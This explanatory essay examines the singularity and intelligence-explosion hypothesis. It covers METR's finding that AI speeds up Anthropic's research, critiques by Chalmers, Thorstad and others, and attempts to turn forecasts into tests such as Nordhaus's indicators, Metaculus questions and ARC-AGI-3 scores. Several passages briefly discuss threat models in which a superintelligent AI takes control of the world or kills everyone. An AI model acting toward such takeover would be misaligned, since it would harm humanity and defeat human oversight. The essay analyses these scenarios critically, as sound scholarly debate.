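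The policy's threshold compares Anthropic's pace both with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen without much help from AI and with the pace it would expect now without that help. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that pace by only about 1.6. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same evidence but reads the policy more loosely, as requiring a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI, and thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

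### From a speed-up to an explosion

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI building its successor by itself. Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that if Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company had "largely met" this definition, which uses evidence of a faster pace to support a claim about autonomy. METR found that people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant, so Anthropic had not met the definition.

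A doubled pace doesn't show that the process can sustain itself, either. Suppose people and new chips produce one unit of progress a year, and each unit improves the research tools enough to produce another half unit. The total is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2. AI has doubled the pace, but progress would die away if the people and chips stopped contributing. Anthropic was still adding computing power throughout the period, so METR's finding is compatible with the view of Cunningham and colleagues.

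Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps these claims apart. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research fully, but as only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. For an explosion, the feedback has to be strong enough to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power. He divides it into three links:

- *Better AI supplies more research labour.* Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ability recently brought a large rise in useful labour.
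- *More labour increases the total research effort.* Here he changed his mind only a little. A doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block progress at once, but the shortage could still bite later.
- *More research effort produces better AI.* This link also looks somewhat stronger, since part of the recent progress came from research becoming easier. The less of the speed-up one credits to AI labour, the more one has to credit to this link.

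The middle link is the least certain. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

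More dramatic forecasts assume that all three links hold. In one, from 80,000 Hours, two years of progress take a year at first, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and she states the condition in her subtitle, "If acceleration compounds". If it doesn't compound, the same measurements are consistent with Anthropic continuing to make two years' worth of progress every year, at a steady rate, for as long as it can pay for the chips.

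## Which objections each definition makes decisive

An objection can refute one version of the singularity forecast and leave another untouched. Before weighing objections, the two sides should check that they disagree about more than a word. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers 2011) describes a way to do this, starting from a story by the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to its north, east, south and west, but he never gets behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

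### Banning the word

Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the parties still disagree about, and whose truth would settle at least part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably about the word.

Suppose an advocate says the singularity will happen by 2045 and a critic says it never will. When they stop using the word "singularity", the advocate says that by 2045 AI systems will do most scientific research and world output will double within two years. The critic finds this quite likely. He had meant to deny that a machine could become infinitely intelligent, which the advocate never believed. They agree on both points, so their dispute is resolved.

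A second critic thinks that new ideas will become so hard to find that world output will never double in less than ten years. She and the advocate disagree about the world, and economic statistics could show which of them is right.

The ban has to cover synonyms such as "intelligence explosion", or the same confusion will return. If the parties then disagree about, say, whether machines will be "more intelligent" than people, they can ban that phrase too and ask which tasks the machines will do better.

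Chalmers suggests handling questions of the form "What is X?" by giving each definition its own numbered word. Singularity₁ might be the first machine that surpasses every human, and singularity₂ the moment when machine intelligence exceeds that of all humans combined. The parties can then debate when each will happen. Chalmers thinks that once they agree about everything else, little of importance depends on which one is *really* the singularity.

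The method can also expose false agreement. Two enthusiasts may both say the singularity is coming even though one expects faster economic growth and the other expects to live forever as software.

Chalmers accepts that words sometimes matter in themselves, as they do in law. American officials who have to write a legal definition of "super intelligence" can't avoid the question by banning the term. He also allows that a few words may be so basic that people couldn't express a real disagreement without them, but "singularity" is hardly one of them. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal accuses careful people of arguing about nothing, and so bears a heavy burden of proof. The singularity debate is at most partly verbal, since the second critic still disagrees when the term is banned.

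### Six objections and five versions

The table shows how six common objections bear on five versions of the forecast. "Decisive" means that if the objection is true, the forecast is false. "Weakening" means the objection makes the forecast less likely without ruling it out, and "irrelevant" means it makes no difference. "Intelligence explosion" refers to Chalmers's version, in which superintelligence follows within decades of human-level AI. "Sustained growth" refers to Thorstad's version, in which general intelligence is the quantity that grows. "Infinite growth" can be in any quantity.

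| Objection | Infinite growth in finite time | Intelligence explosion within decades | Sustained growth over several orders of magnitude | Prediction horizon | Accelerating technology in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Decisive | Weakening | Weakening | Irrelevant | Weakening |
| Diminishing research returns | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening |
| No such thing as general intelligence | Irrelevant | Weakening | Decisive | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
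| Machines do not really understand | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Trends level off | Decisive | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening | Weakening |
| Belief in it resembles religion | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Any physical limit, however high, rules out infinite growth. A critic of the other versions has to show that the limits are low enough to matter. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so engineers can't go on shrinking them for long. That will end one way of improving computers, but it doesn't show how intelligent a machine could be with transistors of the present size. Chalmers says it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation allows, because the range of possible programs is vast. His argument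 is plausible, but it doesn't measure how high the limits are.

The objection that general intelligence doesn't exist is decisive against Thorstad's version, which requires general intelligence to grow a thousandfold. It only weakens Chalmers's version, which he restated in terms of particular abilities. Without general intelligence, he needs some other reason to expect those abilities to rise together.

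A milder objection is that general intelligence exists but has no single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects what it calls the linear model, which places all intelligent beings on one line from less to more intelligent. If that is right, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and such failures don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Critics therefore can't infer much from a chatbot's silly mistake, nor can advocates from its IQ score.

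The forecaster Theodore Modis titled his chapter in the 2012 book edited by Eden and others "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The book's web page, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists replies to the chapter by Vinge and Kurzweil. Thorstad cites Modis to support a more modest warning that people who project an accelerating trend risk neglecting the likelihood that it will flatten. His example is world population, which the United Nations expected in 2019 to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

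If all trends level off, nothing reaches infinity. That does not rule out the other versions, because growth can level off after a thousandfold rise. To refute Thorstad's version, a critic has to say where the ceiling is and why. A ceiling at 50 times the human level would refute a forecast of 100 times that level, but not a forecast of 10 times.

None of the objections is decisive against the prediction horizon, but this is not much of a strength, because the definition claims so little. Slower progress would presumably make the future somewhat easier to foresee, but a single superhuman machine could still baffle people in a stagnant economy.

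### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad argues in detail against sustained growth. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence, and he disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Other critics often deny that the idea is coherent, or that machines will reach the human level any time soon.

Thorstad's first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before considering the evidence, so how much this principle matters depends on how improbable the claim was. Suppose the evidence is twenty times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. It should raise a starting probability of 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. Thorstad doesn't give his own starting probability,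 so an advocate could accept his principle and still reach the opposite conclusion.

The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

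This is probably right, but a forecast depends on how steeply the returns fall. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows where that series ends, along with two series that have slower declines.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Final intelligence, if the first gain is 10 per cent |
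|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.2 times the start |
| 95 per cent | 7 times the start |
| 98 per cent | 130 times the start |

Returns diminish in all three cases. The first would end the explosion almost at once, while the last would pass the hundredfold increase that Chalmers suggests as a standard for superintelligence. Thorstad says that even a small rate of decline compounds into a very large decline over many cycles, but nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether this would happen soon enough in AI.

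His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a computation, making that part a hundred times faster makes the whole about nine times as fast, and no further improvement to that part can make the whole more than ten times as fast. Improving hardware also involves mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

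That is a strong argument against an explosion that takes days, but a much weaker one against Forethought's century of progress in a decade. Forethought's scenario needs a tenfold speed-up, which is close to what the bottleneck in this example allows. Such a bottleneck also limits how fast growth happens but not how far it can go. At nine times the old pace, thirty years would bring 270 years' worth of progress.

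The fourth reason is physical constraints. Besides the size of atoms, Thorstad mentions the heat that densely packed circuits produce and the multibillion-dollar cost of new chip factories. He concludes that growth will slow while people look for ways around such obstacles, and perhaps afterwards too. Since he doesn't say by how much, this reason weakens the forecast without refuting it.

The fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. In the survey that Thorstad cites on chess and weather prediction, gains were also only linear in Go, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. Thorstad asks anyone who believes they are to explain what that means.

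This objection is a serious problem for people who use computing power as a stand-in for intelligence. It matters less to Chalmers, who considers software the main obstacle. What counts as "linear" also depends on the scale, as chess ratings show.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad says that his reasons place a burden on the hypothesis's advocates to produce strong arguments, and that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't done so. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is physically impossible.

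Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support it, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it provides little evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence.

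Chalmers had seen that the thesis was the weak point, and in his reply to the commentaries on his paper he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it. He also described a parody that a teacher had suggested to him. Suppose we could train a superteacher, who teaches better than anyone now alive. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train still better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". But a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily train pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion.

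Even so, Chalmers needs a weaker thesis than the one Thorstad attributes to him. His paper allows the thesis to hold only for some kinds of system and only for a limited number of steps, such as 100, if those are enough to reach superintelligence. Showing that growth must slow down after the two-hundredth step would not refute this version.

Bostrom gives five reasons to think that improving a machine's intelligence could remain easy. Thorstad considers three of them plausible but too weak: engineers might quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain, a machine might absorb the whole Library of Congress, and hardware might get better. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that a machine's general reasoning might reach the point where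 it can drive its own improvement. Thorstad says that without evidence, these two do little more than restate the hope.

Bostrom also assumes that machines have been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips rose enormously, and that better chips are not the same as more intelligence. He seems right on both points, and without this assumption Bostrom has no historical support for hyperbolic growth.

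But the failure of two arguments, from 2010 and 2014, doesn't settle what people should believe in 2026. Advocates have at least three replies to the wider case:

- *Diminishing returns are already in the models.* Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, among others, build them into their models of growth and still argue for the hypothesis. The dispute is then about whether returns fall faster than research capacity rises.
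- *Speed and numbers could stand in for better algorithms.* In his reply to Drew McDermott, Chalmers imagines a being that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project. Even if its algorithms were no better than those geniuses' own, he thinks it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. This comes close to superintelligence, although his own definition doesn't count speed as intelligence.
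- *There is now a measure that has grown exponentially.* Thorstad invited advocates to supply one and thought that nobody had. METR's time horizon, introduced a year after his article, doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. He could answer that it measures the length of tasks and not intelligence, and that spending on computing grew exponentially too.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before also makes the hypothesis less extraordinary than it was in 2024. But the estimate doesn't meet Thorstad's burden because, like the Turing example, it describes growth at only one time.

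His argument does not apply to several milder forecasts. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge", and such research might be enough to produce a machine that surpasses every human. He sets aside the weaker economic claims, so a forecast that world output will double in two years needs separate criticism. His points about growth rates also don't count against a steady rise that takes machines past people over a century.

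### Behaviour and understanding

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The man's answers are excellent, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise give the right answers without understanding anything.

*In the Year 9595* (Shermer, 2012) argues that the singularity is not near and raises a similar doubt. IBM's computer Watson beat the two greatest champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and Shermer asks whether Watson knew it had won and whether it felt proud.

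Chalmers sets this kind of objection aside by stipulating that only behaviour counts. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Similarly, Watson's quiz win did not depend on whether it was conscious.

The stipulation is fair, because Chalmers states it openly and it leaves Searle free to deny that machines have minds. But it doesn't answer objections about behaviour itself, such as Hubert Dreyfus's and Roger Penrose's arguments that no computer could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replies that the singularity doesn't require an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. If so, engineers might build machines that use them too.

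Chalmers takes more seriously the remaining possibility that some non-physical process influences what the brain does and can't be copied or imitated. If so, human-level AI may be impossible. He sees little evidence for such a process but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

Three of Chalmers's commentators objected that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. Susan Greenfield named understanding, Francis Heylighen the body, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replies that his argument works just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", and that engineers can put an AI in a robot's body and surround it with other intelligent systems. The first reply is harder to accept than the second, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine's understanding has increased by 10 per cent.

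One can find out which kind of objection a critic has in mind by asking for a task that a machine without understanding would fail. If the critic names a task, such as running a company for a year, the objection is about behaviour, and a machine's success or failure will count as evidence. If the critic says the machine might pass every test and still understand nothing, the objection doesn't affect any of the five forecasts in the table.

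Searle's objection would affect a definition that promised people life after death as software, because nobody would survive if the software had no experiences. A writer who includes such a promise has to answer Searle, which is another reason to put the promise in a separate clause.

### Prinz and the singularity that has already happened

Prinz (2013), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objects that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". If the reasoning were sound, he says, the singularity would already exist, and in that case we are doomed.

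According to Chalmers, Prinz starts from Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that advanced civilisations could run so many simulated worlds that most beings like us would live in one. Prinz infers that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and we are simulations created by superintelligent beings. He thinks these beings would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.

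Chalmers answers that the simulators would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, perhaps millions at once, and look only at the statistics afterwards. A simulated world that nobody watches would pose little danger to its makers, so they would have no reason to destroy it. Both this answer and Prinz's prediction that the simulators would kill us are guesses about how beings far beyond us would behave.

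Prinz also suggests that disease, war or environmental damage might destroy humanity first. Chalmers replies by pointing to the condition in his conclusion, which says that superintelligence will appear *absent defeaters*. A catastrophe is a defeater, so it wouldn't refute his argument. It would be decisive against an unconditional forecast of superintelligence by 2100.

The claim that the singularity has already happened also depends on the definition. If the word means a break in human history, an intelligence explosion among our simulators wouldn't count, because it didn't happen in our history.

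### The charge of faith

Some critics say that belief in the singularity is religious. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) calls believers "fideists", people whose belief rests on faith, and argues that neither reasoning nor observation supports the belief. Diane Proudfoot's chapter in the 2012 book is titled "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the expectation of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and notes that it has spread to *Rolling Stone* and official American reports. Geraci and Robinson describe how the claims of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec take their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation.

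The likeness is real, at least for writers who promise immortality. But it concerns why people hold the belief, and a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. If villagers expect a volcano to erupt because they have angered a god, a geologist still has to measure the gas and the tremors before telling them they are safe.

The charge does matter for someone who expects a singularity mainly because many clever people expect one. If those people absorbed the idea from their culture, their number adds little to the evidence.

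Bringsjord and Bringsjord also make a claim about the evidence itself, which would weaken the forecast if true and doesn't depend on the word "fideist". In an online discussion, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, one commenter says that if they think the forecast is probably false, they should simply argue against it. Their claim is also partly out of date, because in 2011 there was hardly any observation of AI speeding up AI research, and METR has now published an estimate of it. The later steps, from a speed-up to superintelligence, still lack evidence of that kind.

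Selmer Bringsjord argued against the forecast directly in his commentary on Chalmers. He claimed that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, one that can solve problems no ordinary computer can, and so AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replies that superintelligence doesn't require a more powerful class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. Bringsjord's argument would be decisive only if the definition of superintelligence required a machine to belong to the higher class, and Chalmers's definition does not.

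### Shifting between versions

Although Chalmers set out his premises one by one, he judged that only three of the seven wholeheartedly sceptical commentaries on his paper engaged with his arguments in detail. When a claim is vaguer, critics can avoid the argument even more easily by choosing the version that suits them.

Critics abuse the freedom to choose a definition when they refute the strongest version and claim to have refuted them all. For example, a proof that no machine can be infinitely intelligent doesn't show that governments needn't prepare for machines that do most scientific research, because such machines wouldn't need infinite intelligence.

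To avoid this, critics should name the mildest version their objection refutes and claim nothing about milder ones. For example, if a tenth of all research can't go any faster, the objection refutes every forecast of more than a tenfold speed-up, but none below that.

Thorstad mostly keeps to this rule. He argues that doubt about the singularity hypothesis undermines one well-known argument that AI will destroy humanity, in which a machine quickly becomes superintelligent and takes control of the world. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and he welcomes arguments for danger that don't depend on the hypothesis. But he says their proponents still have to show that slower and less powerful machines could take control, that these machines could cause a catastrophe on that scale, and that people need to act now.

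Advocates can misuse definitions in the opposite way. An advocate might tell an audience that superintelligence will arrive within two years of automated AI research. When an economist objects that factories take years to build, the advocate answers that he only meant that AI is making research faster, and the economist agrees. A week later the advocate gives the same talk and adds that even economists now accept the singularity. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a castle whose defenders lived in an open courtyard, the bailey, and withdrew to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked.

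Advocates who retreat to a milder version of the singularity must also give up any conclusion that followed only from the stronger one, until they have new evidence for it. Bostrom's argument that one project could dominate the world relies on a takeoff so fast that rivals have no time to catch up. Advocates who retreat to slow growth need another reason to think one project could dominate.

The rule applies to hopes as well as fears. Thorstad discusses people who consider having their brains frozen or scanned, expecting a later technology to revive them. The longer they wait, the more likely the company looking after them is to go out of business. So if an advocate recommends this because they expect the singularity in 2045, but retreats to "within centuries" when questioned, they should withdraw the recommendation too.

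Changing a forecast openly is not an abuse. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 based on trends in computer hardware. Chalmers reports that the article's web page is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument in his later work.

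## Writing a test that both sides accept in advance

Advocates and critics will keep switching between versions of the singularity until they agree in writing which observations would settle the forecast. Decision analysts check such wording with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard of Stanford University popularised. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could answer it without having to ask or guess what it means.

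"Will AI transform the economy by 2035?" fails as a test because it doesn't specify how much change counts as a transformation. "Will world output in 2035 be at least twice its 2031 level?" is much better, but it still doesn't specify whether to correct for inflation, whether to allow for lower prices in poorer countries, or which edition of the figures to use, since statisticians revise them for years.

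A question can pass the test and still be useless. "Will a computer beat the world chess champion in 2035?" is clear, but the answer has no bearing on the singularity. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* treats ambiguity and misalignment with what people want to know as separate faults. Fixing one can make the other worse. Replacing "AI surpasses people" with a list of exams makes the question clearer, but the exams may turn out not to matter.

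### What a test has to fix

1. *The quantity*, with its unit.
2. *The data source*, including which edition counts if the publisher revises its figures.
3. *The threshold* that the quantity has to reach.
4. *The time window*, with a starting date and a deadline.
5. *The judge*, who should have no stake in the answer. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself whether it has met its twofold threshold for faster research.
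6. *The fallback* if the publisher closes, changes its method or runs out of hard enough tasks.
7. *The result that counts against the forecast.*

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus wanted an ongoing measure of whether the economy was heading for stagnation or explosive growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) is the published version of work he began circulating in 2015.

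His model divides the inputs to production into information and everything else, such as labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another as relative costs change. If the elasticity is above one, producers keep switching to computers and software as these get cheaper. Since this information capital then helps to produce more of itself, growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually make almost no difference.

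In a revised manuscript from January 2017, Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. He defined the singularity as the point where output growth exceeds 20 per cent a year, which occurs in the simulation when capital's share of income passes about 80 per cent. He then applied six tests to American data.

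| Sign of a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
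| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise between 1960 and 2012 | Weakly positive |
| Hidden gains from technology that show up in other industries | No broad rise in productivity there up to 2014 | Negative |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests were positive, both weakly. If recent trends continued, capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

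The number of positive tests depends on which signs Nordhaus included. Futurism reported that two of seven were positive in the 2015 version. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that the tests apply to only one model of a singularity. Nordhaus also dated the singularity by extending the trends in a straight line, although the hypothesis he was testing is that they will bend upwards. His conclusion is a fair description of the American economy up to about 2015, but it is little help in predicting what happens if machines begin to do research.

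*Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, continues Nordhaus's work and keeps three of his signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops two because they are hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because nobody can be sure which way it would move. The ratio could rise if capital accumulates before automation raises output much, then fall if each machine later produces far more than it does now, so it would be useless in a test.

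The lab tracks 12 indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. For each, it fits a trend to data from before 2020 and simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. It counts a value above 80 per cent of the simulations as mild evidence of transformation and one above 95 per cent as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

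If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators should have shown mild or strong evidence by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators measure nearly the same thing. The two that showed strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have only continued an old upward trend. The indicators for growth in output and productivity, which are closest to what people mean by an economic singularity, remain neutral.

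### Christiano's doubling criterion

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a much simpler criterion in *Takeoff speeds*, where he wanted to define "slow takeoff", the outcome he expected. According to AI Impacts, he suggested that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 per cent. AI Impacts looked for cases in which the world economy had doubled in some period without first doubling in a period four times as long. The cases it found are ancient, including a probable one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

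The criterion compares two routes to extremely fast growth, so it can't settle whether such growth will happen. If output grows by 3 per cent a year forever, it will never double within four years, let alone one, and the test will favour neither side.

"Slow" is also a misleading name, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose that human workers' output grows by 3 per cent a year, that AI systems can do the same work, and that AI output triples every year. At the start of the first year in which total output doubles, AI systems produce about as much as people do. Four years earlier, they produced little more than 1 per cent as much. Total output grows 2.2-fold over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, even though most people living through it would call it sudden. If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output grows only 1.7-fold in the four years before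 the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast.

Yudkowsky rejected the criterion for a different reason. He expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds, so no statistician would ever record the fast growth. Forecasting platforms have trouble with even a perfectly worded version of this claim, because a forecaster who cares only about winning will ignore outcomes in which nobody collects. Rethink Priorities describes the problem as "Dead people can't get paid". Yudkowsky's forecast therefore needs a test of something that happens earlier, such as what AI systems can do.

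### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus asks its users when two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first exist. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90 per cent on sentences whose pronouns only common sense can resolve
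- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Its question about the "first general AI system" is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test using text, images and sound. The system must also assemble a complicated model car and do well on tests of programming and general knowledge.

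On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Both medians had been earlier. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 14 October 2026 in a copy from December 2024, and the median for the first general system was April 2030 in February 2025. The median date for weakly general AI was therefore about 22 months away in late 2024 and 25 months away in July 2026, although AI had improved greatly in between. One possible reason is that developers have little to gain from running the tests these questions require. The Loebner Prize has also stopped, so the judges of the question on weakly general AI need a substitute.

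A machine without hands could transform science and still fail the car task, so the harder question can't test for an intelligence explosion that happens in software. Others think the question is too easy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that it is, but there were only seven of them, and the market's author decides the answer.

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it. This is better than having no procedure, but a critic could reasonably object that developers can pass the test by announcement and that the question's author picks the other voters.

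### Asking a panel whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In April and May, it asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

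The median expert gave the event an 80 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which is lower than the date alone suggests.

The definition is demanding and fairly precise, but the answer to the question depends on what the panel believes. A machine could meet every condition while half the panel denied it, or fail several and still convince them with an impressive demonstration. A footnote also gives a different definition, which requires a system to outperform the *top* human performance on the vast majority of tasks, so panelists who give the same answer may be using different definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so somebody will have to recruit another one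 by 2050, and the result will depend on whom they choose.

The institute misread the answers to an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 30 per cent of the panel to misjudge it as slow, would have answered "30 per cent" for slow progress, which they thought impossible. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

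A jury can still be useful when no instrument can measure something, as long as its members must decide whether specified evidence meets a written rule. The 2026 survey also included a question that needed no jury. Respondents forecast the length of the longest task on which an AI would achieve 80 per cent success in METR's tests by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which had already proved any lower forecast wrong.

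People can agree on a measurement and still disagree about its consequences, so METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results. Advocates and critics could do the same before they settle on a threshold, to make sure they care about the test's result.

### One model, two scores

A published measurement can be ambiguous too. GPT-6 Astra's two same-day scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

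The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, while testing with OpenAI's features shows what a customer might get. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's features and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, well above its best result in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. That comparison exaggerated the advance because the earlier model was tested in the standard harness.

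If an advocate and a critic had agreed in August that "95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" would settle their argument, both would have claimed victory in September. Even a clear pass wouldn't have settled whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games in its test have fixed rules and definite endings.

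ARC Prize had stated the limit beforehand, so it was not moving the goalposts, though it looks that way. But it wrongly predicted that AI systems would need more moves than people even when they solved a game. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Critics who relied on AI systems needing more moves should give up that argument.

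### Practised targets and late results

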